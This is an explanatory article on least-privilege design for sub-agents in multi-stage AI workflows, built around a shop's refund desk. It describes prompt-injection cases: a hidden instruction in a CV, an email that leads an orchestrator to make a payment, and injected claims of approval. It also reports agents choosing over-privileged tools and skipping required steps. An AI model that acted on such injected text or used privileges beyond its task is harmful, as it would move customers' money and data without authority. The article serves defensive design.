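# Least-privilege access for sub-agents in multi-stage AI workflows

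## What least privilege means when several agents share a workflow

Least privilege is the computer security principle that every program and person should get only the access their job requires. It dates from the shared computers of the 1970s. Developers now need it for systems in which several language models divide a job. At a shop's refund desk, for instance, one model reads the customer's complaint, another checks the order and a third issues the refund. Each needs some of the customer's data and some power to act. Applying least privilege means working out the minimum data and powers each model needs, then blocking its access to the rest.

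### Agents, tools and orchestrators

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an *agent* when a surrounding program acts on some of that text. The program gives the model a list of *tools*, each with a name and a description of its inputs. To use one, the model writes a *tool call*, a structured request that names an operation and fills in its parameters. The program then sends the request to the system that carries it out, such as a database or payment service. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes this process as a loop. The model reads its context (all the text so far) and proposes an action, the action runs, and the result is added to the context for the next round. One user request may trigger 5 to 20 calls, according to a figure cited in *ToolMinimize* (2026), a paper on reducing the private data that tool calls expose.

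A tool call goes to a service, which offers *endpoints*, single operations such as reading an order or issuing a refund. The data come in *fields*, single items of a record such as an email address or an order total. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool invocation as any request by which a model causes an outside system to read, compute, send or change something. On this view, both reads and writes need authorisation, though their consequences differ.

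A multi-stage workflow divides a job into *stages*, each with its own purpose, inputs and outputs. Each stage is carried out by a *sub-agent*, a language model with its own tools. The *orchestrator*, which may be a program or a model, starts the sub-agents and passes results between them. Its *router* picks which sub-agent runs next. This allows sub-agents to specialise, but *DelegateGuard* (2026) points out that an orchestrator that hands over a subtask hands over authority along with the data. For example, a sub-agent that summarises a complaint needs access to the complaint, but if it runs on the credentials (the keys by which services recognise a caller) of an orchestrator that can issue refunds, it can issue them too.

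A sub-agent's *scope* is the set of fields and endpoints it has permission to use at a given moment. Its *reach* is what it can actually read or change, which does not automatically match its scope. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, make a related distinction between tool availability, which determines what an agent can invoke, and authorisation, which determines what it is allowed to invoke.

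### Three principles from 1975

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for computers shared by many users in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of them, least privilege, says that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges needed to complete the job. Their main reason was to limit the damage an accident or error can cause. They also noted that when someone misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine if fewer programs held it.

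Under the principle of *fail-safe defaults*, now usually called default deny, designers start from no access and list what they permit, rather than start from full access and list what they forbid. This makes mistakes easier to notice. If an administrator forgets to permit something necessary, a legitimate request fails and somebody complains. When access is allowed by default, forgetting to forbid something dangerous may leave a hole open for years, because everything keeps working.

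*Complete mediation* requires checking authority on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were sceptical of reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. The check must happen at an *enforcement point*, a component that can stop a request before it takes effect.

Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not laws, so a design that breaks one deserves a second look. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that least privilege had become a staple of the profession while complete mediation had "failed to thrive". This is a problem for agents, because a carefully drawn scope doesn't restrict an agent unless some component checks it.

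### Confused deputies and injected instructions

A program can stay within its permissions and still do damage on someone else's behalf. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The staff had licensed the compiler to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler was licensed to write in that directory, and the billing information was lost.

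According to Hardy, the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's permissions, and could not specify which it was using for each write. This is why he called it a *confused deputy*, a program tricked into using its authority for someone else. Narrowing the licence from a directory to the statistics file would have protected the bills, but a user could still have named the statistics file, which Hardy notes also needed protection. Least privilege limits the damage a confused deputy can do but does not stop it from being tricked. Hardy's own remedy was the *capability*, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. A user who must supply a capability can supply only one they already hold.

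Language models reintroduce the confusion in a form that is harder to fix. *Prompt injection* occurs when a model reads text in its data and wrongly follows it as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C describes a model that scores CVs for a recruiter and a candidate who hides an instruction to the model in his CV. People call this indirect prompt injection because the candidate does it without access to the system. Programmers can prevent a similar attack on databases, SQL injection, by using queries that keep data separate from instructions. A language model has no such separation because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it, regardless of who wrote each part.

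David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be properly fixed. He advises relying less on filtering hostile text and more on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. He also cites a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, a model at the refund desk that reads messages from strangers should have about the same privileges as a stranger.

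Using several agents makes the deputy problem worse, because a task's limits can be lost when one agent delegates to another. Surapani and colleagues describe an example in which a user authorises an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance sub-agent, but not the task's read-only restriction. The payment service receives a valid credential from a known caller and makes the payment. Every identity check succeeds, and none can reveal that the request originated with whoever wrote the email.

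Muruaga concludes that the harm from prompt injection depends on what the system has authorised the model to do. An agent without a tool for outside communication cannot mail documents out, whatever text has entered its context. This is right about missing tools, but attackers can still influence how an agent uses the tools it has. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, observe that even a model that ignores every planted command still has to use the data in its reasoning, so outsiders can influence the parameters it writes into legitimate calls.

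### Why agents strain the principles

The 1975 definition refers to the privileges necessary "to complete the job", which an engineer can identify for an ordinary program by reading the code. Zhou and Zhang note that programmers of conventional systems fix the possible sequences of calls in advance and keep the controlling logic separate from untrusted data. By contrast, an agent's sequence of actions is determined at run time by text that mixes instructions with whatever the agent has just read, some of which may be hostile. Different plans may also reach the same goal but need different privileges, so there is no single least set until someone has picked a plan. For example, an agent preparing a report can process the records locally or send them to an outside service, and the second plan requires permission to disclose them.

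Christodorescu and colleagues illustrate this with the task of commenting on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The minimal policy is easy to state. The agent may open that issue and write in its comment box, but do nothing else. Then the user asks for a summary of the same issue. Wiping the agent's context and working out a new policy is safe but loses useful information. Keeping the context preserves that information, but the new permissions must then be worked out while the context contains text written by strangers.

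Letting the model police itself yields no guarantee, as the same paper explains. A checker that correctly refuses 99% of improper requests leaves 1% for an attacker to find. If attempts were independent, a hundred of them would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. It is also hard to decide where to put the check that complete mediation requires. Some agents operate a web browser through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about keystrokes can hardly express "do not change the delivery address".

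Common practice falls well short of least privilege. Christodorescu and colleagues describe the typical agent as having uniform access to all its tools, whether or not it needs them. Models also do not reliably pick the less privileged tool. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test over 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time, even though a less privileged one would have sufficed.

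Least privilege is somewhat easier to apply in a multi-stage workflow than to a general assistant. Nobody can list in advance what a general assistant will need, but a stage that checks orders has the same purpose for every customer, so an engineer can define much of its scope beforehand. However, the workflow also adds handovers between stages, and each one can let authority or hostile text spread further than it should.

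### The refund workflow

In a small example, a shop handles refunds with one record of 10 fields: name, email, postal address, order id, order items, order total, delivery status, card token (a stand-in for the card number), refund history and customer message. Its services offer 8 endpoints: read order, read delivery, read refund history, read profile, write case note, issue refund, send email and change profile. Four sub-agents run on every case, and a fifth, fraud review, runs only if a language model activates it.

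| Sub-agent | Fields it gets | Endpoints it may use |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | customer message, order id | write case note |
| Verification | order id, order items, order total, delivery status, refund history | read order, read delivery, read refund history |
| Payment | order id, order total, card token | issue refund |
| Notification | name, email, order id | send email |
| Fraud review (only if activated) | refund history, postal address, email, order items | read refund history, read profile |

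The customer message is the only field where an outsider can write anything, and only Intake reads it. If the message contains injected instructions and Intake follows them, the most it can do directly is write a misleading case note, because it has no refund endpoint or card token. It could also return a false result to the orchestrator, which dividing the work among agents does not by itself prevent. A single agent with access to everything could have paid out the money after reading the same message. No sub-agent may change a profile, because no stage of a refund requires it and default deny blocks such changes without a specific rule.

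### Five levels of restriction

The table lists the fields and endpoints each sub-agent can use, but these are only some of the things that can be restricted. Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels at which least privilege applies to agents. The coarsest is the *tool inventory*, the list of tools that the model can see. Payment, for example, sees only a refund tool. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats the visible tool set as the agent's standing authority, which is fair when every visible tool works whenever the model calls it. Surapani and colleagues warn that limiting the tool inventory is not enough, because a short list can still contain a very powerful tool.

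Restrictions on *invocation* allow a call only when the current step needs the tool. Payment has legitimate access to the refund endpoint, but it should not call it before Verification has confirmed the order, or call it twice on the same case. Restrictions on the *argument* limit the object, recipient or amount within a call. For example, the refund must not exceed the order total, and the email must go to the address on record. *ToolMinimize* works at about this level, intercepting and checking each call after the model has filled in the parameters and before the tool runs.

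The *data* level concerns what a tool returns. A service asked for an order may return the whole record, though Verification needs only five fields. In *AgentSys* (2026), the main agent must declare which fields it expects, and their types, before it sees any of the tool's output. The raw output never enters its context. A hostile reply therefore cannot add extra fields, though it can still put false content in the declared ones.

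Finally, *delegation* concerns what access a sub-agent receives from whoever started it. If Verification could start a helper to read delivery records, the helper should get access to the delivery endpoint but not the refund history. *CAPMAS* (2026) gives a strict version of this requirement, in which an action may use only privileges that every participant in the delegation chain holds. Security engineers call this narrowing of privileges *attenuation*.

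Restricting access has drawbacks at every level. Notification, as the table defines it, has no access to the order total, so its email cannot include how much money the customer should expect. If the shop wants the amount in the email, denying access to that field is a *false denial*, a refusal of something the task legitimately needs. Surapani and colleagues complain that researchers have no agreed way to score least-privilege mechanisms, and argue that the score should include false denials as well as attacks prevented, delay and the burden on users.

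### Counting scope, and what the count ignores

A crude measure of a sub-agent's scope is its number of fields multiplied by its number of endpoints. Intake has 2 × 1 = 2 field-endpoint pairs, Verification 5 × 3 = 15, Payment 3 × 1 = 3, Notification 3 × 1 = 3 and fraud review 4 × 2 = 8, for a total of 31. If all five sub-agents had all 10 fields and all 8 endpoints, each would have 80 pairs and the total would be 400, so scoping removes about 92% of them. When no model activates fraud review, the totals are 23 with scoping and 320 without it.

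The number is useful for comparing two versions of the same workflow but misleading for almost anything else, mainly because it counts a refund the same as a read. Payment has only 3 of the 31 pairs but can move all the money, while Verification has nearly half the pairs and can't move any. Muruaga has the operator assign each resource a weight between 0 and 1 for the damage its misuse could do, and counts the weights against a fixed budget. A rough version for the refund desk might score a pair at 1 if its endpoint reads, 2 if it writes a case note, 10 if it sends an email and 100 if it issues a refund. These weights are invented and open to dispute. They give a total of 357, of which Payment has 300, or 84%, and Verification has 15.

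The count also doesn't reflect what permissions can do in combination. An agent with two fields and two endpoints, read profile and send email, scores 4. Two agents with the same two fields and one of the endpoints each also score 4 in total. But the single agent can read a customer's profile and email it to an outsider without exceeding either permission, while in the pair, the agent that reads the profile would have to pass it to the one that sends email. Splitting the endpoints helps only to the extent that something controls that handover. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) studies how permissions spread over several agents in an enterprise may combine, which checking each agent separately would miss.

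The pairs also don't record amounts or repetitions, so Payment scores 3 whether it may refund one order up to its total or a thousand orders without limit. Both the 31 and the 400 are somewhat inflated because they include meaningless pairs, such as reading a delivery record paired with an order total, which that action doesn't use.

Finally, the count measures scope but not reach. Verification has 15 pairs only if it sees five fields. If the endpoint for reading an order returns the complete record and no component removes the other fields, Verification has all ten in its context, including the card token, and its count doubles to 30 even though no one changed a permission.

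## Fixed rules that tie access to a stage

Before code can apply the table of fields and endpoints to a request, it has to know which stage the case has reached. Developers usually keep track with a *state machine*, a list of stages that records which stages may follow each one. A case is in one stage at a time and can move only along a listed transition. For the refund desk, the list could look like this:

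| Stage | Endpoints | Main condition on a call | Stages that may follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | write case note | the note belongs to this case | Verification |
| Verification | read order, read delivery, read refund history | the order belongs to this case | Fraud review, Payment, Notification |
| Fraud review | read refund history, read profile | the customer placed this order | Payment, Notification |
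| Payment | issue refund | order, card and amount match the record | Notification |
| Notification | send email | the recipient is the address on record | Closed |

Each sub-agent keeps the fields it had before, but its permissions now depend on the case's current stage. Payment can issue a refund only during the payment stage, and a case cannot move there directly from Intake. Even if a hostile customer message compromises Intake, the case must still pass through Verification before Payment can issue a refund.

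### Checking one request

Whenever a sub-agent calls an endpoint, code outside the model runs a check like this one:

```
check(session, endpoint, args):
    hold a lock on the order throughout         # one request at a time
    stage = stored stage of the session's case  # only the orchestrator writes it
    if the session belongs to another stage: refuse
    rule = TABLE[stage][endpoint]
    if there is no rule: refuse
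    if the names in args differ from those in the rule: refuse
    for each test in the rule:
        if the test does not return true: refuse
    forward the request and record the result
```

The shop also requires a person's approval for refunds above 200 dollars. That limit belongs in the rule for issuing refunds:

```
TABLE[Payment][issue refund]:
    order_id equals the case's order id
    card_token equals the token on the order
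    amount is above 0, and paid + amount <= order total
    Verification ended with the outcome "refund due"
    paid + amount <= 200, or an unused approval covers this order and amount
```

Here `paid` is the sum the shop has already refunded on the order. The code reads it from the refund history, a field that Payment never receives.

Suppose a customer returns a 240-dollar coat and Payment requests a full refund. The stored stage is Payment, the table has a rule for refunds in that stage, and the order, card and amount all match. Verification has found that a refund is due. But refunds over 200 dollars need approval and nobody has approved this one, so the code refuses the request and alerts a manager. She approves it, the approval system records her decision for this order and amount, and Payment's second request goes through. The orchestrator then marks the approval as used and moves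 the case to Notification. The table has no rule for refunds in that stage, so the code would refuse a third request.

Payment can't avoid the manager by asking for 120 dollars twice, either. Even if the second request came from a new case, `paid` would already be 120 and the sum would exceed the limit. A rule that tested each amount separately would have allowed both requests.

Pan and Hou (2026), in *Agent-First Tool APIs*, describe a similar sequence for 85 tools in a commercial system. Their code checks the request's format, the role's permission, the object's place in the organisation and the risk, then waits for approval if the risk is too high. While a request waits, the system stores a snapshot of its parameters so that it can execute exactly what the person approved. Their risk score is less convincing for refunds. It rises one level if an action is irreversible, but drops one level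 if the action affects a single entity and another if it stays within the agent's own store. If these adjustments add up, a refund on one order scores below its starting risk whatever the amount, a problem that a dollar limit avoids.

### STAGE, a workflow with fixed routing

In *STAGE*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of design at BMO Financial Group, a bank. Before any case runs, a language model breaks the written policy into small tasks and arranges them as a graph. Each task becomes a node with its own instructions, tools and fixed result format. Software checks the graph for gaps, people review it, and the team then freezes it.

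A program called the coordinator runs the frozen graph. It gives the current node a snapshot of the case data and only the part of the policy its task requires. When the model returns a result, the coordinator checks its format, saves the accepted facts and follows a permitted transition. The model can report that a transaction looks disputed, for example, but it cannot skip the next check. Luo and colleagues sum this up as "the LLM owns local meaning while code owns control". PolicyGuide, a related system, uses a policy graph to track a model's progress and correct its steps, while STAGE's coordinator executes the graph itself.

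The comparison was between STAGE and a single agent that received the complete policy and managed its own progress. Both used the same underlying model in each comparison. Three public workflows with four models each and two private banking workflows with three models each gave 18 comparisons. Each case ran three times, and the stricter of the two scores counts only cases that succeeded every time:

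| Workflow | Nodes | Single agent, all three runs correct | STAGE, all three runs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral abuse | 6 | 73.0–88.0% | 88.5–95.5% |
| Retail support | 5 | 27.5–60.0% | 65.0–72.5% |
| Telecom support | 13 | 25.0–32.5% | 57.5–92.5% |
| Card disputes | 26 | 24.0–54.0% | 70.0–96.0% |
| Paystub fraud | 25 | 17.6–27.5% | 62.7–82.4% |

The ranges cover the different models. STAGE scored higher in all 18 comparisons, by 7.5 to 66 percentage points, and also had the higher average success rate on single runs.

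The card disputes show that a correct outcome is weak evidence that an agent followed the rules. On the longest procedures, the single agent reached the correct outcome without attempting a forbidden action in 72–77% of runs, but it never completed all the required steps in a valid order. STAGE completed them in a valid order in 70–91% of runs. A refund agent could similarly pay the right customer the right amount without checking the delivery record, and nobody would notice until a case where the check mattered.

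Luo and colleagues then removed one part of the design at a time, using two models on two of the workflows. When every node received the complete policy instead of its own part, the three-run score fell by 22.5 to 74 points. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the graph then did no better than the single agent. Both scored 25% on telecom support, and on card disputes the graph scored 16% and the single agent 24%. When the model chose the next node itself, scores fell by 12 to 56 points. This was a harsh test of model routing, because the model could jump to any node, including ones the policy does not allow next. A model choosing only among permitted nodes might do much better.

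The two experiments are good evidence for short, relevant instructions and for routing in code, but they didn't test tool restrictions, because each node's permitted tools stayed the same throughout. Luo and colleagues measured task reliability and ran no attacks, so the gains don't show that STAGE resists prompt injection. They acknowledge that STAGE would enforce a mistake in the frozen graph on every case, and they did not measure how much work it takes to write and maintain such a graph. The bank's policies and its roughly 100 synthetic cases are private, which makes those results hard to reproduce.

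The added reliability was expensive. Claude Haiku 4.5 cost between 5.3 and 14 times as much per case under STAGE as it did alone, partly because nodes produce structured evidence and repeat work when a result fails the format check. Giving each node short instructions instead of the full policy also cut the cost by 25.5–82.7%.

### Agent Script and tool lists

Salesforce similarly divides work between code and the model in Agent Script, the language for defining agents on its Agentforce platform. Salesforce says the current version of the platform has been generally available since February 2026. A developer writes some instructions as conditions and actions, which the platform executes as code, and others as text for the model to interpret. According to Salesforce's *Agent Script Reference*, each action belongs to one subagent, so subagents that need the same action must each have their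 own copy.

The developer can attach an `available when` condition to an action. If the condition is false, the platform removes the action from the model's list of tools. In Salesforce's bank transfer example, the transfer action stays hidden until `validation_passed` is true. That variable starts as false, and code sets it to true only after checking the accounts, the amount, the transfer limit and the balance. The platform also fills in the accounts and amount from stored variables, so the model doesn't write them. At the refund desk, the same technique would keep Payment from choosing which card gets the money.

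Conditions can also apply to whole subagents. Salesforce's *Agent Script Pattern* on business rules hides the order-management subagent, which handles refunds, until the system has verified the customer. According to the page, the model can call any available action, even one its instructions don't mention. So once the customer is verified, an instruction such as "issue refunds only when appropriate" sets no hard limit.

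Other frameworks let developers list the tools each agent can use, but the defaults differ. In Anthropic's documentation as of May 2026, a subagent defined without a tool list inherits every tool available to subagents. A developer who forgets the list therefore grants them all, which is the reverse of default deny. One of Anthropic's examples also illustrates Surapani and colleagues' warning about powerful tools on short lists. It gives a subagent three tools for running tests, but one is Bash, which runs commands on the computer, and the list doesn't limit those commands to tests.

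As of January 2026, OpenAI's Agents SDK checks at runtime whether each function tool is enabled, which allows a tool to appear only in a certain stage. But the check treats every other type of tool as enabled, so a developer needs a different way to restrict those.

A tool list that stays the same for an agent's whole task may still be too broad. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, recommend changing it at every step. Their example is a plan to calculate a cost and then email the result. During the calculation the agent should have only the calculator, so that no injected instruction can make it send an email at that point. They reported that, as of September 2025, the frameworks CrewAI and LangGraph could support this. The restriction protects only the current step, so hostile text in the calculation's result could still end up in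 the email, which the plan permits.

### Compiling a written policy with NOMOS

Somebody has to write the rules, and most organisations have their policies in ordinary prose. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, built a compiler that turns such a document into checks on tool calls. A language model works only in the preparation. At run time, ordinary code decides whether each call may proceed, in a few microseconds. (Progent, by contrast, uses a model to write a policy for each task.)

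NOMOS first splits the policy into clauses. A model then proposes rules for them, each specifying the tools it guards and a condition from a fixed, human-prepared vocabulary. The model does this five times, and NOMOS keeps only the rules that appear in a majority of the attempts. A rule is either a prohibition, which blocks a call while its condition is true, or a precondition, which blocks the call until its condition is true. When information is missing, a precondition blocks the call, while a prohibition lets it through.

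Before the vote, code checks whether each proposed rule could work. It looks for conditions that no available tool could satisfy and for rules that read a parameter the tool doesn't have. It restricts requests for the user's confirmation to tools that change something. It also checks for deadlocks. In one case, the model turned a clause about authenticating customers at the start of a conversation into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools that perform it. No conversation could have got past the first step, so the compiler kept the rule but exempted those two tools. The refund desk would have the same deadlock if a rule blocked Verification from reading an order until the order was verified.

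Such defects were common. The checks repaired or rejected 29 of 79 proposed rules for an airline and 7 of 53 for a retailer. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks in a separate experiment, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not work. Rules written by a stronger model still needed checking. One of them would have refused every call to all 14 airline tools.

A rule that passes these checks is free of the listed defects, but it may still misstate the clause it came from. The airline's policy stated that customers could not modify basic economy flights, and the compiled rule blocked every call to the tool for changing flights. This also blocked upgrades to a better cabin on the same flights, which another part of the policy allows. The checks cover each rule separately, so they don't rule out deadlocks in which two rules each block the tool that would satisfy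 the other. They also can't detect a clause that never became a rule. The compiler extracted candidate rules from only 6 of the airline policy's 8 sections and 8 of the retailer's 12.

The compiled rules still greatly reduced policy violations. On τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, the share of state-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. Yu and colleagues counted violations with a separate set of handwritten rules, so NOMOS was not used to evaluate itself. The airline agent made a third as many changes as before, mainly because the gate refused many of them, but it completed more tasks consistently over repeated runs. Task success at the retailer did not change significantly.

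Unlike Luo and colleagues, Yu and colleagues also tested attacks. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark that places injected instructions in the data an agent reads. In its banking tasks, attacks succeeded in 46.5% of 288 trials without NOMOS and in none with it. The agent still attempted the attacker's call in 122 of the trials with NOMOS, but the code blocked it every time. AgentDojo comes without a policy, so Yu and colleagues wrote one themselves, knowing what kinds of attacks it would face, which is a reason to treat the results with caution.

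### How fixed rules fail

Of the retailer's 40 remaining policy violations, 21 fell under two clauses that NOMOS had never encoded, one on where refunds may go and one on exchanging an item for itself. NOMOS allows any call that no rule covers. Default deny would block a tool that nobody had thought about, but it would not help if a rule permits refunds without checking the card. The refund check therefore refuses any parameter that the rule doesn't list.

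Forgotten conditions are harder to find. In Pan and Hou's text, actions with irreversible effects always require a preview, but their state machine has an unconditional transition that skips it. One remedy is to have someone other than the rules' author write a second list of requirements, and then replay old cases against both the rules and the list. The second list can have the same gaps, however, as Yu and colleagues' handwritten rules at first missed the same two clauses. The researchers found the gaps only after another language model reviewed a sample of 160 calls and they checked its disagreements against the transcripts. The shop should therefore also compare a sample of past decisions with the policy itself.

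A rule can also have no effect. In an early rule set for AgentDojo's Slack tasks, NOMOS attached a prohibition on unknown recipients to tools that have no parameter named "recipient". The condition was never true, so the rule blocked nothing, and all 15 successful attacks went through one of these tools. Checking the parameter names in the rules against those in the tools can catch this error before the rules go live. Writing the rule as a precondition would also have exposed the error, because the tools would have stopped working.

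#### State that a model can write

The scheme depends on the stored stage being correct. If a model can change it, an attacker who influences the model can choose which permissions apply. Salesforce tells developers never to let the model set a variable that controls a gate. Salesforce's *Control agent access and decision making with variables and filters* (2025) had already made the same point about the flag that marks a user as verified.

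By contrast, Salesforce's *Agent Script Pattern* for required workflows lets the model's judgment determine the next step. In its example, a model conducting a job interview asks whether the candidate has the legal right to work. If the model accepts the answer, it sets a variable that the code uses to choose the next step. This is acceptable for choosing the next interview question, but at the refund desk it would let a customer persuade the model to move to the payment stage.

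The remedy is to give the model no tool that writes such variables. Salesforce's *Agent Script Reference* says developers can omit the keyword `mutable` to keep a variable constant, or link it to a source such as the identity of the customer in the chat, which prevents the agent from setting it. Neither option suits a stage, which has to change as the case proceeds, so code should set the stage variable from the result of an action. The same page says that an API can also change a variable marked as external, so the shop would have to control who may call that API.

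Even in STAGE, where the model cannot write the stage, the result it reports determines which permitted transition the coordinator follows. If Verification wrongly reports that a refund is due, the case moves to Payment without breaking any rule. Code should compute the answer when the records settle the question, for example by checking that the warehouse has received the coat. If the decision needs judgement, the 200-dollar limit at least caps the money lost to a mistake.

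#### Claims without evidence

A precondition protects access only if the evidence for it is reliable. If the refund rule accepted Payment's statement that a manager had approved the refund, an injected sentence could satisfy the rule. NOMOS therefore accepts facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, not from what the agent says about itself. Yu and colleagues tested this with 144 attacks that injected text claiming the account holder had approved the payment, and none reached its goal.

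But in 7 of them, the agent sent money to someone the account holder had paid before. The rule treated any payment to a known payee as one the user had requested. A better precondition would match each payment to a specific request, though Yu and colleagues have not tested one.

The refund desk needs a stricter standard than NOMOS, because its user is a customer with something to gain. A message saying "your manager already agreed" is evidence only that the customer wrote it. Approval should come from the approval system's record, which neither the customer nor any sub-agent can edit.

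#### State that is out of date

Facts can change between the system's check and the action. In Salesforce's bank transfer, the script avoids repeated calls by fetching the balance only if it has not already done so. If the customer spent the money elsewhere in the meantime, the script would still use the old figure. Saltzer and Schroeder's distrust of remembered checks applies here. The simplest remedy is to read critical facts again immediately before the action and prevent other requests from changing them until the action is complete. Facts can also change while a request awaits approval. Pan and Hou's snapshot preserves what the manager agreed to, but another employee may have refunded the order in the meantime, so the code must run its tests again when the approval arrives.

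Permissions can also last longer than needed. Agent Script doesn't hide an action after the model has used it, so the model may call it repeatedly while its condition remains true. Salesforce advises developers to make the condition false in code once the action has run. If that code is in the block that normally runs after the model's response, it won't run when an action displays its output directly to the customer, because the platform then skips the block. Salesforce's solution is to move such code to the start of the next subagent.

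NOMOS uses up a confirmation each time the agent changes something, so retrying after a failed attempt requires a new one. This prevents one "yes" from authorising a series of different actions, but it can annoy people. A second model reviewed the refusals in runs that had otherwise succeeded and judged 48 of those refusals unnecessary because the customer had already agreed to all the changes together.

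#### Legitimate exceptions

Fixed rules work poorly when the right action depends on something nobody knew in advance. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, NOMOS stopped every attack but reduced the agent's success on ordinary tasks from 90.5% to 14.3%. Its rules blocked actions on any person, channel or link that the user had not named, but many legitimate tasks required the agent to find these by reading. The banking rules caused a milder version of the same problem. They blocked payment of a genuine bill because the recipient's account number appeared only in the bill. A rule based on the number's source could not have distinguished that payment from a fraudulent one.

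Some of these false denials are avoidable. Yu and colleagues replay new rules over recordings of an agent that worked without them and count how often each rule would have blocked a call in a successful run. In a telecom example, one rule forbade asking for payment while a bill was overdue, which is when the company needs to ask. The rule had passed all the earlier checks, but it would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests.

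The workflow needs a permitted way to handle the remaining exceptions. Suppose the customer with the 240-dollar coat has closed the card account she used. The rule correctly prevents Payment from sending the money to a different card, and Payment should not be able to relax it. Instead, the table can include a transition from Payment to a human review stage, where an employee confirms the customer's identity and authorises the new card for this order, this amount and one attempt. If the shop sees the same exception every week, it can write a rule for it and test the rule by replaying past cases before using it.

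## Language models that choose which sub-agent runs

Code can check whether a manager approved a 240-dollar refund, but it can't easily judge whether a customer's refund history looks suspicious. Three coats returned in two months may mean fraud or a batch with broken zips. The refund desk leaves this judgement to a language model, which decides after Verification whether to run a fraud review. A model that chooses which sub-agent runs is called a *model router*. Each sub-agent has its own fields and endpoints, so the router's choice also determines which data and powers are used.

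### What a router reads and returns

Frameworks such as LangGraph represent a workflow as a graph of steps. According to *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration* (2026), the developer writes a function that reads the workflow's current state and selects the next step. That function can contain ordinary rules or a call to a language model. The framework checks that every step is reachable and that the state has a consistent format, but not whether the routing logic covers every case. A function that never selects fraud review can pass these checks if the graph has an edge to that step.

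Model routers often work from descriptions. Every sub-agent has a short summary of its abilities, known as an *agent card*, and the router looks for the card that best fits the task. *Knowledge Base-Aware Orchestration* (2025) lists Google's Agent Development Kit and AWS's Multi-Agent Orchestrator among the systems that work this way. At the refund desk, the router's input and answer could look like this:

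```
Case:        Verification found that a refund is due
             order total 90 dollars, 3 earlier refunds in 60 days
Candidates:  fraud_review   looks for signs of refund fraud
             payment        refunds an order that passed Verification
Answer:      {"next": "fraud_review", "reason": "3 refunds in 60 days"}
```

The candidate sub-agents come from the table of permitted transitions. When no refund is due, code can send the case to Notification without asking the model. The model's answer has no effect until the orchestrator acts on it. Code checks that `next` names one of the candidates, sets the case's stage and starts that sub-agent with the tools and credentials its stage allows. If the model chose Fraud review, that sub-agent can then read the customer's postal address, which no other sub-agent receives. The model's reason should be logged but should not affect what a sub-agent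 can access.

Large systems have too many candidates for one prompt. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) describes a way of choosing among *skills*, packages of instructions that an agent loads for a particular task. The platform first scores each skill as

α × (similarity in meaning) + (1 − α) × (keyword match),

where α lies between 0 and 1, and keeps the K skills with the highest scores. Another model then compares the task with the full text of each skill on this shortlist. It picks the best one whose tools all lie within the permitted set. This order has a drawback. If all K skills need forbidden tools, the model has nothing to choose from, even if a permitted skill ranked just below them. Filtering by permission before making the shortlist would avoid that. But a skill that scores too low for the shortlist still can't run, however badly the task needs it.

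Routers may also read text written by outsiders. The ranking prompt in *SkillsVote* (2026) labels the user's query as untrusted and instructs the model to use it only to identify the abilities the task needs. The model must also return an exact number of existing files from one directory. Code can check the file names, but the label is only text, so the model may ignore it. The refund desk can reduce this risk by leaving the customer message out of the router's input. The router then decides from Verification's result and the shop's records, but it misses any useful information in the message.

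### Picking a sub-agent or assigning its scope

The router has no endpoints of its own, so it scores zero field-endpoint pairs no matter how much it reads. But it can activate the scope of every sub-agent it can start. Developers can easily overlook this because the instruction they write, such as "choose the agent best suited to the task", doesn't mention permissions.

A router's control over access depends on what it is allowed to output. *OpenGo* (2026), which describes a robot dog, separates choosing a skill from setting its parameters. The dog's language model may do both, but it must choose skills from a validated library and keep parameters within set bounds. It can't send arbitrary commands to the motors. A router for sub-agents can be limited in a similar way, or it can be allowed to write each sub-agent's list of fields and endpoints itself.

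Suppose the refund router can only pick sub-agents with fixed scopes. The four that run on every case have 23 pairs, and fraud review adds 8. If the router activates fraud review with probability p, the expected scope is

23(1 − p) + 31p = 23 + 8p.

With p = 0.1, the average is 23.8 pairs. The worst case is 31, even if an attacker controls the router's output, because each sub-agent on the list has a fixed scope. If the router can also assign scopes, it could give all five sub-agents all 10 fields and all 8 endpoints, which raises the worst case to 400. In ordinary use, both routers might average 23.8. The average helps estimate how much customer data the workflow normally exposes, but security depends on the worst case because attackers don't pick their cases at random.

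### Misrouting without an attacker

In *ordinary misrouting*, the router picks the wrong sub-agent by mistake. *Knowledge Base-Aware Orchestration* attributes these mistakes to agent cards that omit a relevant ability or overlap with each other. If the cards for Verification and fraud review both said "checks refund history", the router would have little basis for choosing between them. Such errors can be serious even without an attacker. For example, STAGE became much less reliable when the model chose the next node.

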